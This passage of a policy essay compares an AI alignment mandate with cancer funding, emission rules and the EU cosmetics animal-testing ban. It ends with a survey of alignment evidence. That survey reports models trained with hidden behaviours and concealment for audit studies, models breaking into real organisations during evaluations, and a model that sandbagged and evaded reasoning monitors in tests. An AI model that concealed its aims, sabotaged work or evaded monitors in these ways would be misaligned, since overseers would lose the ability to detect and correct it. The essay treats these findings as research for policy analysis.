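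The money did not buy a cure by 1976. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer was about 8% higher in 1991 than in 1971. It has since fallen by about a third, in large part because people gave up smoking. In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), John Bailar and Elaine Smith called decades of effort on treatment a qualified failure and recommended more work on prevention. That was a little harsh on some treatments, since doctors could by then cure most testicular cancer and much childhood leukaemia. But some of the drugs they used were already in trials or in use when Nixon signed the Act.

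The search for human cancer viruses shows what happened where the science was missing. The institute already had a large programme for this search, run partly through contracts that officials awarded for specified work. A committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder reviewed the programme in 1974 and concluded that scientists had not known enough to justify so narrow a target. The programme did not find a virus behind the common cancers. Yet in 1976 Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, who had grants from the institute, discovered that a cancer gene in a chicken virus was a copy of a gene in normal cells. Scientists came to see cancer as a disease of the body's own genes, and companies eventually designed drugs based on this idea. Two of the best known, Herceptin and Gleevec, reached patients in 1998 and 2001.

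The funding therefore did support discovery. It produced knowledge that nobody had ordered, and more than twenty years passed before that knowledge led to widely used drugs. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the research had begun before the Act.

### Practical needs that led to basic science

The strongest challenge to the sceptics comes from scientists who worked on fundamental questions because somebody needed the answer. Donald Stokes, a political scientist, collected such cases in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). He objected to placing research on a single line from pure to applied, because a researcher can seek understanding and usefulness at once. His examples were Niels Bohr, who wanted to understand the atom and had no product in mind, Thomas Edison, who wanted a working light and didn't care much about the physics, and Louis Pasteur, who wanted both understanding and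 practical results.

Pasteur's work also complicates Rosenberg's example. In 1856 a manufacturer in Lille asked him why alcohol made from beet juice was going bad. His research on fermentation led him to microbes, and later to the germs that cause disease. The bacteriology that medicine had lacked for centuries thus grew partly out of problems faced by distillers, winemakers and silk growers. Patients' demand for cures had not produced it, but the distillers happened to raise a question that a chemist with a microscope could answer.

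Rosenberg himself came to reject simple accounts of innovation in which science always comes first. In *An Overview of Innovation*, Kline and Rosenberg describe innovation as disorderly and say it needs both technical knowledge and a good sense of the market.

Emission rules had a similar effect on chemistry. After carmakers fitted catalytic converters, they needed to know why the catalysts wore out and how to use less platinum and rhodium. Scientists at General Motors and Ford published detailed studies of how exhaust gases react on metal surfaces. In 1986 a General Motors team and a chemist at Sandia, a federal laboratory, reported fundamental work on how carbon monoxide reacts on single crystals of rhodium. Gerhard Ertl, who won the 2007 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, worked out how carbon monoxide burns on platinum, the reaction that a converter relies on. Emission rules were only one reason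 for his research, which also depended on vacuum equipment that the electronics industry had made possible.

The chemists were explaining a device that already worked and that an exhaust test could check. Under an alignment mandate, researchers would need to understand the science before anyone could trust the test.

Alignment research often fits Stokes's description of Pasteur. Interpretability researchers want both to understand how models work and to release safe ones. Developers already employ such researchers, so a mandate would increase an existing demand. Whether the extra money and attention would help depends on whether today's researchers can answer the question, as Pasteur could answer his, or whether it is still out of reach, as the question of human cancer viruses was in 1971.

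### A mandate with funded science

Pressure from law or markets can lead to basic research, since distillers and emission limits both drew scientists into fundamental work. But a mandate alone is an unreliable way to obtain missing science. A mandate alongside funded research has a reasonable chance of producing some of it, though not by a set date. Pasteur was a professor on a state salary when the distiller came to him. The General Motors team worked with a federal laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency paid for prototype scrubbers while it was defending its rule in court.

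The scrubber evidence is mixed, since Taylor and colleagues found that public research spending explained little of the yearly change in patents. But scrubber makers mostly needed better engineering, which companies have good reason to pay for themselves because they can patent a part such as a nozzle and charge for it. A company would find it much harder to charge rivals for a discovery about how AI models form aims, especially if a regulator published the evidence for others to check.

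This weakens a mandate's incentive even when the prize is large. In the earlier example, a developer sure that the rule would hold needed a 5% chance of winning $100 billion to justify a $5 billion search. If five developers could all use the proof once one of them found it, and they split the market equally, the finder would earn $20 billion and need a 25% chance. If the five also shared the cost, each would pay $1 billion for a chance at $20 billion, and a 5% chance would again be enough.

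Developers could arrange shared research themselves, unless competition law stopped them, as the 1969 settlement stopped the carmakers from sharing emissions research. A government could also pay for it. For example, it could fund a large public collection of models with known bad aims, which would help every developer measure how often a misaligned system passes its tests. No single company has much reason to build such a collection for its rivals.

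Advocates can fairly say that AI developers are far richer than the vaccine makers or turbine inventors were, and that some already fund basic research without being told to. AI agents that do alignment research might also make the delay between discovery and use shorter than it has been in medicine, though nobody knows by how much. Bishop and Varmus's discovery took 22 years to lead to a widely used drug, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

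## The European ban on animal-tested cosmetics: a deadline for new ways of proving safety

American pollution rules required a cleaner product or process, whereas an alignment mandate would require a new kind of evidence. The European Union has made a similar demand of cosmetics companies. In 2003 it set dates after which they could no longer run new animal tests to show that a shampoo or sunscreen was safe. They still had to show safety, and the dates applied whether or not anyone had found another way to do so.

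### The deadlines of 2009 and 2013

In 1993 EU legislators voted to ban the sale of cosmetics with animal-tested ingredients from 1998. They postponed the ban twice because replacement tests were not ready. They tried again with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/15/EC* (2003). France voted against the directive, according to the European Parliament's *Cosmetic products* (2003).

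The directive contained two bans. Under the testing ban, companies could no longer test finished cosmetics on animals inside the EU from September 2004, or ingredients from March 2009. Under the marketing ban, they could not sell a product in the EU if they had tested its ingredients on animals anywhere in the world to meet the EU's cosmetics rules. This ban also began in March 2009 for tests of most kinds of harm, including skin burns, eye damage and poisoning by a single dose.

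Legislators delayed the marketing ban until March 2013 for three kinds of test, because there were "no alternatives yet under consideration":

- repeated-dose toxicity, or harm from small amounts taken in every day for months or years
- reproductive toxicity, or harm to fertility or to an unborn child
- toxicokinetics, or how the body absorbs a substance, breaks it down and gets rid of it

A European Commission timetable also gave skin allergy the later deadline of 2013, because allergies develop only after repeated contact. Cancer had the same deadline. Until then, a company could test for these harms outside Europe and still sell the product in Europe.

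The directive required the European Commission to propose new legislation if the tests would not be ready by 2013. The Commission found that they would not be, but left the ban unchanged. It explained in *On the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013) that legislators had chosen the dates for the sake of animal welfare, knowing that scientists might not be ready, and that another delay could "seriously diminish determination" to develop new tests. The Commission also considered exempting new ingredients of special benefit, but thought that this would favour large manufacturers and leave officials arguing about what counted as a benefit.

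The ban still allowed one narrow exemption, for an ingredient that was already in wide use, could not be replaced, and had raised a specific health concern. The European Commission said in a 2019 report that it had never granted this exemption. Companies therefore had good reason to believe the deadline would hold, while American carmakers often had less reason to believe in theirs. One member state's inspections found three breaches of the marketing ban in hundreds of checks (European Parliament, 2019).

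### What the experts forecast

In 2005 a panel of 75 experts published estimates of how long each replacement would take. In 2010 the Commission asked 39 experts to look again at the harms with a 2013 deadline. Zuang, Munn and colleagues summarise both exercises in the introduction to the second panel's review, *Alternative (non-animal) methods for cosmetics testing* (2011), usually cited as Adler et al.

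The table compares the forecasts with the position in 2026. The main source for the 2026 position is the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), and the source for eye irritation is *Current EU regulatory requirements for the assessment of chemicals and cosmetic products* (Pistollato, Madia and colleagues, 2021).

| Kind of harm | Sales ban | Forecast in 2005 | Forecast or position in 2010 | Position in 2026 |
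|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin corrosion and irritation | 2009 | Corrosion done, irritation within 5 years | Done | Replaced |
| Eye irritation | 2009 | 5 to 15 years | Partly replaced | Non-animal methods available |
| Poisoning by a single dose | 2009 | 5 to 15 years | Partly replaced | Still partial |
| Skin allergy | 2013 | 5 to 15 years | 2017 to 2019 | Accepted combinations of tests since 2021 |
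| Toxicokinetics | 2013 | 5 to 15 years | 2015 to 2017 for the missing models, later for full replacement | Models still in development |
| Repeated-dose toxicity | 2013 | No estimate | No estimate | No full replacement |
| Cancer | 2013 | No estimate | No estimate | No full replacement |
| Reproductive toxicity | 2013 | No estimate | More than 10 years, or no estimate | No full replacement |

The review is inconsistent about reproductive toxicity. The experts on that subject thought replacement would take more than ten years, but according to the overall conclusions, nobody could estimate the time.

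The forecasts have held up fairly well, although the first panel was too hopeful about toxicokinetics and poisoning by a single dose. Animal tests for both still lack a full replacement, as do those for the three harms in the table that the panel could not date. The same industry has produced new skin tests under the same law. Some campaigners against animal testing thought the second panel too pessimistic and expected that regulators could soon do without many of the tests.

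The second panel's estimates assumed that researchers would have all the money, staff and equipment they needed and that their studies would succeed. This was close to asking whether a firm with unlimited money could name a method that would work. The experts could name methods for skin allergy and estimate when they would be ready, but they could not do so for repeated-dose toxicity or cancer, so showing safety without animals in those two areas was still something like an open scientific question.

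### Skin: the tests that arrived

To test whether a chemical irritates skin, a laboratory now puts it on a small disc of skin grown from human cells, rinses it off and later measures how many cells are still alive. Under the standard method, a chemical that kills at least half of them counts as an irritant.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose test guidelines are accepted by regulators in its member countries, adopted the skin-model test for corrosion in 2004, only a year after the directive, and the one for irritation in 2010. Researchers had been growing human skin since the 1970s, at first to treat burns. The directive therefore pushed a prototype into regular use, as the American rules did with oxidation catalysts.

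Skin allergy is a better case for judging whether a deadline can produce new methods of proof, because in 2003 no animal-free test for it was close to acceptance. But immunologists understood much of the process, and had known since the 1930s that chemicals that bind to proteins tend to cause allergies. Researchers had something to measure at each step: the chemical enters the skin and binds to proteins there, the skin becomes inflamed, immune cells called dendritic cells react and travel to the lymph nodes, and T cells multiply.

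Companies developed tests for three of the steps:

1. Procter & Gamble mixed the chemical with fragments of protein and measured how much of the protein it used up.
2. Givaudan, a fragrance maker, engineered human skin cells to glow when a chemical triggered their defences.
3. The Japanese companies Kao and Shiseido used a line of human immune cells and looked for the surface markers that dendritic cells show when they react.

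They published these methods in the years after the directive, although some of the work had begun earlier. By 2013 the European Commission had reported that reviewers had finished assessing the first two. It warned that none of the three could replace the animal tests on its own.

In June 2021, eight years after the ban, the OECD adopted Guideline 497, which sets out fixed ways of combining such tests. In the simplest, a laboratory runs up to three tests and accepts the result that two of them give. The experts' forecast of 2017 to 2019 covered validation but not regulatory acceptance, which they thought usually took another two to five years, so it was about right. *Alternative Methods for Skin-Sensitization Assessment* (Gądarowska, Kalka and colleagues, 2022) describes the new methods as now replacing animal tests.

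Advocates of an alignment mandate can fairly claim this as a success. Firms under legal pressure invented new ways to prove safety, and regulators came to accept them, but the firms knew which process they had to detect.

Testing whether a chemical can cause an allergy was also easier than measuring how potent it is. According to Zuang and colleagues, the strongest sensitisers are up to 100,000 times as potent as the weakest, so a company that knows only that its ingredient is a sensitiser cannot say how much of it is safe. The 2021 guideline could sort sensitisers into two potency classes, which is much less precise than a safe dose. An AI test that showed only whether a model ever deceives its users would leave a regulator with a similar problem.

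### Whole bodies: the tests that did not

Toxicologists can see how a chemical affects every organ of a rat that has eaten it for 90 days, whereas cells in a dish show how one tissue reacts without the hormones, immune cells and breakdown products that reach it in a living body. Zuang and colleagues report that scientists poorly understood many of the mechanisms behind long-term poisoning, cancer and reproductive harm. Researchers could build a test for any mechanism they knew about, but could not tell how many they had yet to discover.

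Even a good cell test's results must be converted into a dose for a person. Proteins, plastic and the cells take up part of the chemical, so the concentration that acts on the cells can differ a hundredfold from what the laboratory added. Toxicologists can measure this concentration and use computer models of the body to estimate what dose would produce it in a person. In 2010 they still lacked non-animal models for absorption through the lungs and for excretion by the kidneys and liver.

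Governments and companies paid for research on these problems. The European Commission made about €238 million available for work on alternatives to animal testing between 2007 and 2011. The Commission and the cosmetics industry then each put €25 million into SEURAT-1, a five-year programme on repeated-dose toxicity with more than 70 research teams. Larger European projects followed, and in 2024 the US National Institutes of Health approved a programme of $35 million to $40 million a year for ten years.

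By June 2026 these efforts had produced useful partial methods but no full replacement for animal testing. According to a chapter on repeated-dose toxicity in the European Commission's staff document, completely replacing animal studies is "still not scientifically (or regulatorily) possible" in the European Food Safety Authority's field. The Commission still plans to design a set of non-animal tests for cancer and reproductive harm that can reliably separate harmless substances from potentially toxic ones.

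#### Did the ban speed up the work?

The Commission believes that the cosmetics rules sped up the validation of new methods. In 2013 it called them a "key accelerator" and pointed out that researchers had validated 13 new methods between 2003 and 2009, compared with six between 1998 and 2002. But the second period was longer, so the rate rose only from 1.2 methods a year to about 1.9. With such small numbers, some or all of that increase of roughly half could be chance. Public funding was also growing, and the EU had been running a centre to validate alternative methods since 1991.

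The kinds of methods that appeared are better evidence than how many appeared. According to *Alternative in vitro and in silico models to reduce animal use*, a 2026 review of research on skin, scientists developed most of the alternative models in that field to meet the need to test cosmetics. Other industries now use them too. This fits the evidence from vaccines and wind turbines that demand helps most with products that researchers are close to finishing. The allergy tests were further from completion, needing about 15 years of invention and validation after the directive. The law did not bring a replacement for the long-term animal studies close to completion in 23 years, even with research funding alongside it.

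Some progress came from regulators requiring less evidence. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed 400 pesticides for which companies had run toxicity studies on both rodents and dogs. Dog studies had set the safe daily intake for 101 of them, but in nearly all of those cases, ordinary variation between experiments and differences in body weight could explain why dogs seemed more sensitive. The 90-day dog study looked like the most relevant evidence for only five pesticides, and regulators may now drop it. Officials could similarly discover that part of an alignment demonstration was unnecessary, but they would need a long record of earlier decisions to learn from.

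### How companies sold cosmetics without the missing tests

Companies kept selling cosmetics in 2013, although the industry had told regulators that it could not meet the deadline, according to a legal commentary on vLex. They had several lawful ways to complete a safety assessment when no replacement test existed.

The European Commission confirmed that companies could rely indefinitely on animal tests done before the relevant deadline. A firm that made a new cream from ingredients with a full set of old tests needed no new ones. The 2009 ban applied in full to tests for single-dose poisoning and genetic damage, although non-animal tests only partly covered these risks. For these, the European Commission (2011) said that industry "has to rely on existing data".

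Companies could also argue that people would absorb too little of an ingredient to be harmed. Toxicologists judge this with a threshold of toxicological concern, an amount so small that it is very unlikely to harm anyone, even if the chemical's own effects are unknown. They derive it from the known effects of chemicals with similar structures. Suppose the threshold for an ingredient is 90 micrograms a day, and somebody uses 8 grams a day of a body lotion that contains 0.01% of it. That puts 800 micrograms on the skin. If a tenth passes through, 80 micrograms enters the body, and the company can argue that the lotion is safe without testing the ingredient for long-term effects. At 0.1%, 800 micrograms would enter the body and the argument would fail.

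This method resembles the inability argument for AI. It works for traces of a preservative but not for a main ingredient, much as the inability argument fails for strong models. The thresholds come from old animal studies on hundreds of other chemicals. In 2010 the experts thought the method was promising for cosmetics but wanted better data on skin and lung exposure.

Finally, companies could use results from animal tests done to comply with another law. Most cosmetic ingredients are also used in medicines, detergents, food or other products, and the EU's general chemicals law, REACH, can require animal tests as a last resort. In the European Commission's view, a company may use those results in a cosmetics assessment if it clearly ran the tests to meet the other law. It may not use tests it ran to satisfy a foreign country's cosmetics rules, and the EU's highest court took a similar position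 in 2016.

Knight and Rovida's *Continuing Animal Tests on Cosmetic Ingredients for REACH in the EU* describes how animal testing has continued under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, even for ingredients used only in cosmetics. The European Chemicals Agency ordered Symrise, a German manufacturer, to test two sunscreen ingredients on animals under REACH, and an EU court upheld the order in November 2023. The cosmetics ban removed one reason for animal testing, but REACH still required it.

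Lawmakers writing an alignment mandate might want similar allowances for models already on sale or for uses that another regulator covers. A model's record in public use would then serve as safety evidence, as the old animal data did for cosmetics. This would keep existing products available, but the record would be weak evidence about a much more capable successor, the kind of system a mandate would mainly target.

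### New ingredients

A company that invents an ingredient solely for cosmetics cannot rely on old results. If people would absorb too much of it for a threshold argument, the company may have no lawful way to finish the safety assessment. The Commission accepted this in 2013, reasoning that the ban would not endanger consumers because a company that could not show its product was safe could not sell it. The ban therefore halts such ingredients until toxicologists find a replacement for the animal tests.

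There is little good evidence of what losses the halt has caused. The Commission judged that the ban could reduce access to new ingredients but found the effect very hard to quantify, and companies and campaigners disagreed about its size. The Commission promised to track cases in which a company could not complete a safety assessment, but that record would not include ingredients that chemists never tried to develop.

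The ban's drawbacks were small enough for legislators to accept, since shoppers could still buy sunscreen and shampoo made from thousands of older ingredients. People needed new cosmetics less urgently than California came to need electricity. A halt on new AI models would probably have far greater drawbacks.

The EU has not repeated this approach for chemicals in general. In June, the European Commission (2026) published a roadmap for phasing out animal tests in chemical safety assessments. Non-animal methods must protect people, animals and the environment as well as current methods do before replacing them. Mondaq's *The End Of Animal Testing?* notes that the roadmap is not binding and covers 15 areas of law, and that the Commission has committed to taking the legal steps for its short-term actions by the end of 2029. For pesticides and medicines, the Commission therefore wants replacement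 methods in place before a ban.

### What toxicologists could compare their tests with

Before 2009, a company could show that a cosmetic ingredient was reasonably safe by testing it on animals, a method regulators already accepted. Europe banned these tests because they hurt animals, and legislators could have allowed them again if the new methods had failed badly. An alignment mandate would start without any accepted method, so legislators could fall back only on containment or a halt.

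The old animal tests also gave researchers results to check new tests against. To validate an allergy test, scientists run it on chemicals whose effects they already know from animals or patients. If it misses 10 of 100 chemicals known to cause allergies, and those 100 are typical, they can be 95% confident that it misses between about 5% and 18% of all such chemicals. Nobody can give a comparable estimate of the chance that a misaligned model passes an alignment test.

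Animal tests are an imperfect reference because some chemicals affect rats and people differently. When a new test disagreed with the rat results, the new test might have been more accurate. To find out, toxicologists had to use human data where they existed, and they were still comparing imperfect measurements. Alignment researchers can check their tests only against models with planted aims.

Chemicals also lack evaluation awareness, meaning they cannot recognize a test and behave differently because of it. A substance may act differently in a dish than in a body, but for physical reasons that researchers can trace, such as sticking to the plastic. A test that gives the wrong result for a chemical will therefore give the same wrong result when repeated.

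## Whether any working demonstration of alignment exists

California certified working exhaust converters in 1964, but they did not work well enough to meet the limits Congress set on car exhaust in 1970. Under an alignment mandate, the developer has to produce evidence, so the equivalent of those converters would be a method of demonstrating alignment that someone has already tried on a real model and that gave the right answer.

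The candidate demonstrations at the end of 2026 differ in how much they show. Some only describe what a proof would look like and mark the steps that researchers cannot yet supply. In auditing exercises, researchers hide a fault in a model and see whether someone else can find it. Companies have assessed models they sell and published a verdict on each. In a few cases, a developer has compared its test results with what the model later did, which is the closest any candidate comes to a test under real conditions.

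### Finding a fault that somebody planted

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. This is probably the best laboratory precedent, because the auditors were blind and mostly succeeded. But it involved one model with one fault, and the same teams can't repeat the test once they know the answer. In another 2025 exercise, investigators who could only converse with a set of models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

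Sheshadri and colleagues wanted an exercise that anyone could rerun, so they used an AI agent instead of human teams and made many more models for it to investigate. They started from Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. One copy flatters its users. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that fakes the expected answers and presents it as a solution.

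The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model like them had behaved that way. Many copies then revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. The harsher method directly penalised revealing it. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing disclosure produced 56 models.

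The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It talked to each copy, used whatever extra tool it had, and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives its average success rate over 16 attempts on each of the 56 models.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
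| A helper that makes the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies many different openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from the Petri audit tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal workings towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. The tools that do raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest copies, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the copies with the harsher silencing. The honesty tool did worst, partly because it made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. These results are discouraging for anyone who expects interpretability to supply the proof, although Sheshadri and colleagues think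 further work could have got more out of the tools.

The best tool exposed the fault in about 85% of attempts on copies trained on documents. On copies trained on conversations, the overall average implies a success rate of about 31%. Against the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and received the harsher silencing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Every group had the same 14 behaviours, so the chance that a bad model passes an audit depends heavily on how it acquired its bad aim. Nobody knows which group a model that went wrong in ordinary training would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues accept this, and add that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model that is fairly easy to interpret.

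AuditBench also does not measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a sound model. Every copy had a fault, and the investigator's instructions were to find it. An auditor under a mandate would have to decide whether a model had a fault at all, and an investigator that always returns ten suspicions could never clear a model.

Much of the remaining work is engineering. The investigator was a small model with a limited budget, and it never used the simple version of the raw-text tool in two thirds of the attempts where that tool was available. At other times it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, Petri's summaries described one copy growing more excitable as its conversations went on, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy. A stronger investigator would presumably make fewer such mistakes, and developers can pay for one.

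A high score on planted faults would not show how often the same audit misses natural ones. A collection of models whose accidental faults were later discovered would help measure this. Developers are starting to accumulate models with mild natural faults, and a mandate could require them to keep and share these models instead of retraining them. The 56 models with planted faults are already public, so a small shared collection exists without any mandate.

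### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic's cards also give the company's judgement of how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. These judgements concern models in commercial use, unlike studies of planted faults.

Anthropic's risk ratings changed during 2026. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic argued that the model's risk of sabotage, defined as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, was "very low but not negligible". In June it found that Mythos 5 behaved about as well in tests as Opus 4.8. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. The rating was still "very low", though thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes a qualification that the risk was higher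 than for models released before Mythos Preview.

Six days later Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 was one of the models and that the evaluations went back to April, so at least some of the misbehaviour probably happened while the company was still publishing ratings of "very low". The break-ins are evidence that Anthropic had not anticipated in its earlier assessments how the models would behave. They are not clear evidence of bad aims, because the models may have mistaken real systems for practice targets.

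On 1 September, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to the incidents, which it said had increased its uncertainty.

Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, its most comprehensive alignment test. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, writes that the audit put the model through roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios and that the model beat recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the risk at "low", a worse rating than Opus 5 received two months earlier with worse audit scores.

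The rating can get worse while the scores improve because it also depends on how much Anthropic trusts its tests, and that trust fell over the summer. The number of scenarios also limits what the audit could show. Even a perfect record over 2,000 independent scenarios would only put the failure rate below about one in 670, by the same rule as for the coding assistant.

#### The argument behind the rating

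The Opus 5.5 card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Most of that report's alignment argument concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 is for internal use only and is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore rates Opus 5.5 partly by its resemblance to other models. Aircraft makers also certify variants by comparing them with an approved design, but they know which changes affect the result.

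Anthropic breaks its argument into claims and gives a likelihood for most of them. It distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which shows up across most situations, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

| Claim about the models | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| They have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low expected harm |
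| They have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| The same claim, going by experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| The same claim, going by experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The same claim, going by these models' own training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The same claim, going by the alignment tests | Unlikely |
| Harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts and that nobody has found | Low expected harm |

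The "very unlikely" in the third row rests on the four rows below it, none of which is as strong. Several weak lines of evidence can support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Anthropic may mean other numbers, but suppose "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and a reader starts at 50%. If the four lines are independent, together they reduce the chance of hidden misalignment to about 0.6%. If all four would be wrong for the same reason, the chance stays near the 15% that the best of them gives alone.

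Anthropic's lines of evidence for alignment could easily share a weakness, because its good experience with earlier models depends partly on tests that those models may also have recognised. The company says the limitations of its argument include the possibilities that models are more aware of being evaluated than it believes, that their covert abilities are stronger than it thinks, that their behaviour changes suddenly as they grow, and that context-dependent misalignment is more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

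Later claims in the report concern safeguards around the models. A "low" rating therefore describes the risk from a model in Anthropic's environment, and a model with somewhat bad aims could receive that rating. The argument might satisfy a statute about safety, but a regulator enforcing a statute about alignment would want the third row by itself.

#### Who checks the ratings

Outsiders have examined some of this evidence. METR, an independent testing organisation, reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025 and broadly agreed with its conclusion, though not with every step. METR and the firm Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release. But in its summary of the card, Anthropic cites outside testing to support its finding about the model's ability to do AI research, and bases the alignment rating on its own report. The August report also contains a review by Claude, which is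 hard to count as independent.

Redwood Research, a safety research group, has shown what closer checking might look like. OpenAI found that, in some recent training, automated graders had read the models' private reasoning during scoring, and it investigated whether this had taught the models to hide things. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and invited other companies to send similar documents. A law could make such submissions routine, much as the EPA's hearings brought out what the catalyst makers knew.

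Any frontier developer could write a risk report now, and a rule requiring such reports, with paid outside reviewers, would spread an existing practice. But to turn a report's finding of "low" risk into proof a court would accept, researchers would need to know how much good behaviour in tests reveals about aims a model might hide, and nobody knows this yet.

### Safety cases with steps missing

Researchers have also tried to write out the whole safety argument in advance, to show which parts are missing. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of its own. Contributors included researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Redwood and the British government's AI Safety Institute. The three main arguments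 are that the system cannot scheme, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, and that safeguards would stop it. Evidence that the system is aligned appears only as possible support for these arguments.

The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, later came closer to the subject of a mandate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl, who had led the earlier work on safety cases, and three colleagues considered an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. They suppose that the developer trains the agent through debate. Two copies of a system argue about an answer in front of a judge, in the hope that it is easier to expose a false step than to defend one. Their case depends on four claims:

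1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

A developer could gather evidence for most of these claims using methods it more or less understands. It can measure debating skill, although it would also have to show that the agent was not holding back during training. It can choose a setting in which one false result does little damage. Continuing to train the agent during use is expensive, but developers know how to do it.

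The claim that skill in debate brings honesty is about what kind of system a training method produces, and a developer cannot establish it by running the method on a larger scale. Buhl and her colleagues say it depends on open research problems. If those were solved, much of the remaining work would be engineering, so their sketch can help a legislature decide which research to fund. Even then, the sketch would cover only the honesty of one agent in one job.

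None of these researchers expects certainty. In its 2024 safety case sketches, Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible". It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A statute that used the word "prove" without defining it might therefore demand more than the people writing safety cases think is possible.

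#### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment. Deployment is the stage that safety cases are meant for, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them.

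Apart from containment and monitoring, the guidelines ask developers to do the following:

- avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and tune the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment
- clean the training data with both AI agents and human reviewers
- track how often the model recognises tests, and stop if the rate passes a set threshold
- keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning

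According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which discusses the full list, OpenAI also wants staff to write down their dissents before a run, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve the run.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. thezvi welcomes the guidelines but thinks a company could follow all of them and still lack a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Buhl and colleagues had a similar objection to lists of up-to-date tests. The threshold for recognising tests comes closest to answering this objection, since it would at least stop a developer from relying on tests that its model had clearly recognised as tests.

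Rules could get every frontier developer to adopt most of these practices within a year or two. That would make training more careful, but a regulator still would not know whether a particular model was aligned.

By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases internally. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" while it is still training and testing a model, so it relies on isolation instead. Once a model has wider access, in ordinary use by staff or customers, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls around it. Evidence of alignment therefore matters most after release, but most proposed mandates would require developers to produce it before then.

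### Astra's good scores and less readable reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It was also better at staying within its authorised scope and less likely to take destructive actions in realistic office settings.

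Astra was also harder to monitor. Many models reason in written steps before they answer, and testers read those steps for signs of bad intentions. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes Astra's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well this works compared with previous models. According to OpenAI, Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating material. When testers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

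OpenAI cautions that the findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that a model that can hide on request may never do so otherwise. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that the problem may be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

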